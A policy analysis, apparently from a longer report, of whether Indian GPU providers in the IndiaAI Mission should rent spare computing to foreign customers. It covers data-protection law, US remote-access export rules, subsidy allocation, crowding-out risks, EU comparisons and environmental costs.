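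India's data-protection law places fewer duties on providers handling foreigners' data than on those handling Indians' data. The Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 exempts most processing of personal data about people outside India if an Indian company does the work in India under a contract with a foreign company. The provider must still protect the data with reasonable security, and a serious failure can bring a penalty of up to ₹250 crore, several times the value of E2E's American contract.

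Most of these provisions do not apply yet, and the main duties begin in May 2027 under the timetable the government published in November 2025. Until then, older rules require reasonable security for sensitive information such as passwords, health records and financial details. CERT-In's directions, which also apply now, require companies to report many security incidents within six hours and keep system logs for 180 days.

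European customers must also comply with the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which lets companies send personal data freely only to countries whose protection the European Commission has recognised as adequate. India is not one of them. The Berlin start-up would normally sign the Commission's standard contract terms with the Indian provider, and it would have to assess whether Indian authorities could obtain the data. Encryption and control of the keys would be important parts of that assessment, because Indian law lets the government order companies to intercept or decrypt information on grounds such as national security.

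For many AI projects, the easiest way to avoid most of these requirements is to send no personal data, as when a company trains a model on weather records or computer code. The start-up could remove patients' identities before uploading their records, but detailed medical data is hard to anonymise fully, and European regulators may still treat poorly anonymised records as personal data.

### Which rules could still change?

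The remote-access rule is in force, but BIS is accepting comments on it until 19 January 2027. Morrison Foerster advises companies to comment on the 12 million TPP limit and on how BIS adds up computing across linked sites. If BIS halved the limit, any Mission provider could rent only 378 H100s to Chinese customers.

The rule's unusual origin makes changes harder to predict. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written it, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (BIS, 2026) describes the aim as preventing companies from using remote computing to get round existing chip limits. Officials with that aim could well tighten the rule if Chinese developers began splitting their work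 among many small providers.

The legality of rentals before 19 November is also in doubt. In the new rule, BIS makes claims about the legality of earlier data-centre projects that served Chinese companies remotely. Morrison Foerster calls these claims contestable, and they are hard to reconcile with the bureau's own opinions from 2009 and 2014. A provider that has ever had large Chinese customers may need legal advice, even if it no longer serves them.

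In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS clearer authority to control remote use of chips, much as it controls shipments. The Senate does not seem to have passed it. If it became law, BIS could more easily restrict small rentals and rentals to companies on the Entity List, which the November rule mostly does not cover.

The greatest risk for Indian providers is probably that Washington changes India's status. The US commerce secretary can add countries to the five that now need licences, after consulting other senior officials. BIS has also said that it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and that it may respond with import restrictions or new licence requirements for chips. One careless provider could therefore make it harder for the other companies and the Mission to buy more GPUs. This gives the Indian government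 a reason to supervise foreign sales even when it has no financial stake in them, but the October report mentions no system for doing so.

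## Does selling abroad serve the Mission's purpose?

Selling GPU time abroad is not one of the Mission's stated aims, but it could serve them indirectly by keeping providers in business until more Indians need their chips. The main danger is that providers will rent out to foreign customers the large groups of linked chips that Indian model-builders need. The government could reduce that risk by giving Indian users priority, but nobody seems to have reported such a rule. Making access easier for Indian users would serve the Mission more directly, though it would probably earn providers less in the short run.

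### The Mission's aims

When the Cabinet approved the Mission in 2024, it promised to spread access to computing, develop Indian AI models and secure "tech sovereignty", according to PMINDIA. A later notice from the government's Office of the Principal Scientific Adviser listed "technological self-reliance" as one of IndiaAI's goals.

Some of the official language is more compatible with exports. The Cabinet also hoped to improve India's "global competitiveness", and the objective in NeGD's *Empanelment of AI services on cloud* (2025), a government press notice, is to make India a hub for developing AI. Renting computing to foreign customers would make India a hub only in a limited sense, because an American company that trained a model in Mumbai would keep the model and India would earn only the rent.

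The government has never ranked these aims. In 2024 Mohanty asked whether self-sufficiency was a separate goal and whether the government expected a financial return. The answers affect how much exports are worth to the Mission. If the goal is cheap computing for Indians, foreign sales matter only through their effect on supply. If the goal is self-reliance, an Indian company's dollar earnings have some value, although the company will probably spend much of that money on more American chips.

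Most of the subsidy promised so far is for domestic models. *India Wants AI Champions, Where is Its AI Industry?*, by Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan, cites an analysis by the news site ThePrint of 304 approvals up to 8 October 2026. Foundation-model builders had 16 of the approvals but 83% of the promised subsidy, about ₹1,058 crore out of ₹1,275 crore. Government departments and state-owned companies had 12.5%. Researchers, students and fellows had 0.8%, and some researchers received ₹18, or about 20 US cents. That leaves less than 4% for everyone else, including ordinary start-ups.

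Takshashila Institution's *India AI Mission* (2026) put the model-builders' share at over 85% in February, so the pattern is not new. Measured by money, the Mission has made the least progress on its aim of broad access, and foreign customers did not cause this.

### The case for selling idle hours

Renting an unused chip to a foreign company takes nothing from Indian users. Tyagi (2026), in *What the Union Budget 2026 Can—and Should Not—Do for AI*, argues that computing capacity brings few wider benefits unless its users keep it fully and continuously busy. The chips also age quickly, and Sahdev expects a GPU bought in 2026 to be scrap by the mid-2030s.

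Officials argued for exports mainly as a way to support the providers' finances. The Mission rents most of its capacity, so it needs companies that can afford to keep buying chips, and bidders in round four warned that costs and short contracts made this difficult. However, the official who spoke to Business Standard wanted the companies to "remain profitable", which is less urgent than saving them from bankruptcy. None of the 14 providers has said it is close to failing, and Yotta is planning its largest purchase yet. A smaller provider might need exports to stay in the Mission, but there is no public evidence that one is about to leave.

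Another argument for selling abroad is that the companies bought and own the chips. The ordinary subsidy goes to the user, so a foreign customer paying a commercial rate receives no public money.

The government used similar reasoning about Sarvam in November 2026, when the company began offering customers access to AI models, including Chinese ones. Critics objected because Sarvam had received public support to build Indian models. According to the Hindi newspaper Amar Ujala's report *सर्वम एआई पर चीनी मॉडल का विवाद* (2026), the government replied that its support was for Indian models and that Sarvam's commercial services were separate. Sarvam said those services ran on GPUs it had bought with private investment.

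The providers' case for selling abroad is at least as strong for chips they financed themselves. It would be much weaker for GPU time covered by the proposed five-year purchase, because the government would already have paid for it.

### Could foreign customers crowd out Indian users?

At October's prices, a provider earned ₹153 for an hour on an H100 from the Mission's on-demand users and about ₹255 on the world market. If a Mission user and a foreign customer wanted the same chip, the provider would have a good reason to choose the foreign customer.

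At present, few companies are likely to face that choice with small customers. The 20,461 GPUs that had no assigned user in early 2026 would supply about 179 million GPU-hours in a year of continuous use, 19 times the total that the government had sanctioned for its 237 ordinary projects by August. Even if only half of those GPUs were installed, ordinary demand could grow almost tenfold before it used all their capacity.

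Teams building large models are much more exposed to foreign sales. Sarvam, for example, needed 4,096 chips in one place. If Yotta had rented most of its H100s to a foreign developer for a year, thousands of idle chips spread across other companies would have been little use to Sarvam.

Companies that expect to earn more abroad could also offer the Mission fewer chips in the next round, crowding out Indian users before the chips are installed. This would be hard to see because no Indian user would lose an existing rental.

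Giving Indian users priority would answer most of this objection. Providers could sell abroad only the hours that approved Indian users had not claimed, and export contracts could include a right to recall the chips after a fixed notice period. IndiaAI's monthly timetable for applications would give providers some warning.

Foreign customers would want a discount for accepting that their GPUs could be recalled at a month's notice. The 46% discount typical of spot rentals would reduce the price from ₹255 to about ₹138, which is slightly below the L1 price but far better than earning nothing. The discount for a month's notice should be smaller, because a spot customer may have only minutes to save its work. But recall would suit some customers badly, particularly those that need the same machines for months.

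The government could instead take a share of export revenue. If foreign customers rented 10,000 H100s for half the year, a 10% share would raise about ₹112 crore. That would pay the 40% subsidy on roughly 18 million H100 hours, almost twice the total sanctioned for ordinary projects. But the government did not buy these chips, so the charge would amount to an export tax. The charge would be easier to defend if providers were reselling hours from the five-year purchase.

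Business Standard reported no priority rule, right of recall or revenue share, and later coverage doesn't seem to mention one either. The only condition the officials gave was that foreign customers could not have the L1 price. That condition does not protect Indian access and may slightly weaken it, because it means providers should always earn more from an hour sold abroad than from one sold through the Mission.

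### How the European Union treats commercial and foreign users

The European Union has used some of these safeguards on its public supercomputers, which it and participating countries buy through a body called EuroHPC JU. The EU's AI Factories are hubs that use these machines to develop AI models (EuroHPC JU, *AI Factories*).

The 2021 regulation behind the programme limited commercial work to 20% of the EU's share of time on each machine. Commercial users paid market prices, and the fees went towards running costs. Users generally had to be based in the EU or in a country associated with its research or digital programmes. The EU has since opened the machines further to AI start-ups. Governments can set limits like these more easily when the public has paid for the hardware.

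The planned AI Gigafactories are closer to the Indian scheme because they depend heavily on private capital. EUbusiness' *EU launches €30 bn AI Gigafactories call to boost Europe's computing capacity* (2026) reported in July that the EU wanted up to seven. Each would need at least €4–5 billion, according to *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026) by the policy organisation Open Future, and the tender calls for a "predominantly industrial, market-driven model". Open Future describes the public contribution as guaranteed demand, which also fairly describes India's five-year purchase.

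Brussels is letting companies from the United States, Britain, Japan and India take part in its AI gigafactories to attract capital, according to Economía Digital's *Bruselas abre las gigafactorías de IA a países de fuera* (2026). This concerns who may build and invest, not who may rent the chips, but it suggests that a government relying on private money has to accept some foreign involvement, even in a project meant to make it more independent. India could still attach conditions to new contracts, but would find it harder to impose them on chips that companies have already bought.

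### Public support, land, power and water

A second objection is that public demand helped providers finance their chips, so the public should have some say in who uses them. This objection has some merit, as Yotta's order for Sarvam and E2E's credit rating suggest.

But a customer cannot normally block its supplier's other sales, and the Mission received computing at a low price in return. Other public support goes to the whole industry. The Core, a business publication, notes that Indian data centres have "Infrastructure Status", which gives them access to cheaper long-term credit. If this support justified a ban on exports, it would justify one for almost every data centre in the country.

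The federal government has chosen to encourage exports. *India woos global tech, bets big on AI data centers* (Krishnan, 2026) explains that the tax holiday for foreign cloud companies is part of the government's effort to make India a global hub for AI. It would be odd to exempt an American company's exports from tax but stop E2E, which pays Indian tax, from exporting from the same city.

The environmental objection applies to both companies. The India Forum's *The Looming Energy and Water Burden of India’s Data Centres* describes companies expanding into developing countries as they face power and water limits and local opposition elsewhere. BOOM's *Blocked In Virginia, Built In Vizag* reports that some of the servers in India are going into drought-prone states that have no environmental law specifically for data centres. An ICICI Securities report, covered in *India Rises as Global Data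 Centre Hub Amid US, Europe Capacity Crunch* (2026), projects that the industry's water use will more than double by 2030.

The extra burden from the Mission's existing chips is fairly small. If all 20,461 unassigned GPUs were installed and each used two kilowatts, they would need about 41 megawatts, or 2.6% of India's 1,600 megawatts of data-centre capacity in June 2026. Two kilowatts is a high estimate for most of these chips, and using the chips would require no new land. The objection is much stronger when a company constructs new buildings to serve customers abroad. States could partly address it by charging those companies the full cost of their power and water, but this would not solve a local shortage.

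### Rhodium Group's warning

In October 2026 Tiwari and Goujon of Rhodium Group considered the same questions for the whole data-centre industry. They argued that India was building computing capacity faster than the country could use it, and that the new data centres would therefore mainly serve foreign customers.

Tiwari and Goujon's evidence is clearest on construction. Companies had committed more than $300 billion over the previous year, and forecasts for the next three years ranged from a tripling of capacity to a sixfold increase. Construction is going ahead even though a typical project can need 30–40 approvals. They attributed the boom to the tax holiday, cheap construction and state concessions on land, power and duties, and took the low use of subsidised computing as a sign that Indian demand was not driving the boom.

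Two other sets of figures, however, suggest that India is short of data-centre space. In Bloomberg Tax's *India Moves to Lure Data Centers Despite Land, Energy Challenges*, Sunil Gupta of Yotta said that India creates 20% of the world's data but has only 3–5% of its data-centre space. A study by the property company JLL, reported in Prokerala's *India's data centre capacity expected to jump to 6 GW by 2029* (2026), found that 2.8% of space was empty, a record low. Customers took 101 megawatts in the first half of 2026, while developers delivered 85.

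Gupta and JLL both have a commercial interest in expansion, but their figures could be right without contradicting Rhodium Group's. JLL counts space that tenants have taken, and a foreign cloud company can take space in Mumbai to serve customers in Europe, as Tiwari and Goujon expect. Gupta's comparison does not show how much of India's data anyone wants to process with GPUs. The phrase "faster than it can use it" is therefore best read as a claim about Indian users, not a prediction that the buildings will be empty.

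Their second argument is political. The United States needs more computing than it can supply at home, while India can build capacity but lacks users. India's large IT companies could also help American firms sell AI in countries where those firms have little reach. Tiwari and Goujon conclude that a country so involved with foreign computing and models "cannot be neutral". They expect India to ask for something in return, including stable tariffs and reliable access to the best American models.

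Dependence on American chips gives Washington influence over Indian providers, whoever their customers are, but "cannot be neutral" is probably too strong. Sarvam's decision to offer Chinese models shows that an Indian company can combine American and Chinese technology, and Tiwari and Goujon themselves think Chinese models are attractive for India's own AI development. The Lowy Institute argues that putting infrastructure in India will not achieve sovereignty without better regulation and more domestic innovation.

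The November rule has made much of Tiwari and Goujon's warning that Chinese developers would want to rent India's spare capacity out of date. In Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December, Goujon and Ben Reynolds wrote that Washington might channel Chinese customers through the big American cloud companies or enforce the restrictions strictly, though they thought a muddled policy between the two was most likely. Either of the first two policies would leave little Chinese business for Yotta or E2E.

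The forecast of local opposition is more relevant to them. State governments justified their incentives partly by promising jobs, but data centres employ too few people to keep those promises. Tiwari and Goujon expect residents to ask what they gain from data centres that mainly serve overseas clients, especially where land, water or power is short. They think states are more likely than the federal government to withdraw incentives.

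The Mission's 45,081 onboarded GPUs would account for less than 6% of India's data-centre capacity even if each drew two kilowatts. Selling their spare hours abroad would have little effect on India's foreign policy or water supply. The providers could still suffer if public anger at much larger foreign projects led a state to withdraw cheap land or power from all data centres.

### Other ways to use the chips

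Faster access would be the most direct alternative to exports. EuroHPC JU's *Playground Access to AI factories* describes a trial service that gives small companies and new users access to the European AI Factories within two working days, first come, first served. In India the wait can be 45 days. With so many chips unassigned, IndiaAI could probably raise its limit for automatic approval without making anyone else wait. The Takshashila Institution's proposed vouchers would go further, but users might spend them with Amazon or Google.

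The government could also create more Indian demand. Tyagi wants it to buy Indian AI products for public services, which would give their makers a reason to rent GPUs. Mohanty suggested prize competitions for uses such as predicting floods and detecting disease. Gujarat has started a shared GPU service for its departments, public institutions and selected start-ups, according to IANS's *Gujarat rolls out state-wide GPU framework to support AI projects* (2026). It is unclear whether Gujarat rents these GPUs from the Mission's providers. If it bought its own, the providers may be left with even more idle GPUs.

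Sahdev would spend any additional money on data instead. He argues that computing gets cheaper without public help, while good Indian-language data becomes scarcer as machine-written text fills the web and some languages lose their last fluent speakers. He wants the government to pay people to record their speech and to digitise court records, radio archives and university theses. The Mission's original budget allocated 23 times as much to compute as to the datasets platform.

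His argument about price looked weaker in 2026, when GPU rents rose sharply. He also writes as though India were buying the GPUs, but under the original terms the companies bear most of the loss as their chips age. The five-year purchase would make that criticism more accurate. His point about permanence is harder to answer, because a recording of a dying language keeps its value, while an unused GPU-hour is worth nothing. But better data would not put many more chips to use soon. Training more engineers might do so sooner, because some potential users can't run a bare server, and the Mission budgets only about a fifth as much for skills as for compute.

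Giving larger allocations to fewer teams, as Hari Balaji of EY India recommended to Singh, would put the chips to use fastest. But model-builders already receive more than four-fifths of the subsidy, and Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan argue that an industry needs many small experiments as well as a few champions. Concentrating the chips further would support the Mission's aim of building domestic models but weaken its aim of widening access, which is already less well served.

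The government could also buy less. Tyagi notes that GPU use at India's national supercomputing facilities fell from around 60% in 2023 to 57% in 2024, and argues that companies build capacity when they see customers for it. In January 2026 Vaishnaw said that smaller language models could meet many real needs, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *When India’s AI Ambitions Met Fiscal Reality*. If so, India may need fewer of the most powerful chips than its targets suggest.

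The Mission's budget is a further reason to postpone the purchase. The Takshashila Institution reports that the government cut the 2025–26 budget from ₹2,000 crore to ₹800 crore and set aside ₹1,000 crore for 2026–27. Even at ₹115 an hour, the five-year purchase would cost slightly more each year than the 2026–27 budget, before users paid their share. Postponing it would leave more money for data, training and ordinary users. It would also deny providers the guaranteed income they want, which would make foreign customers more important to them.
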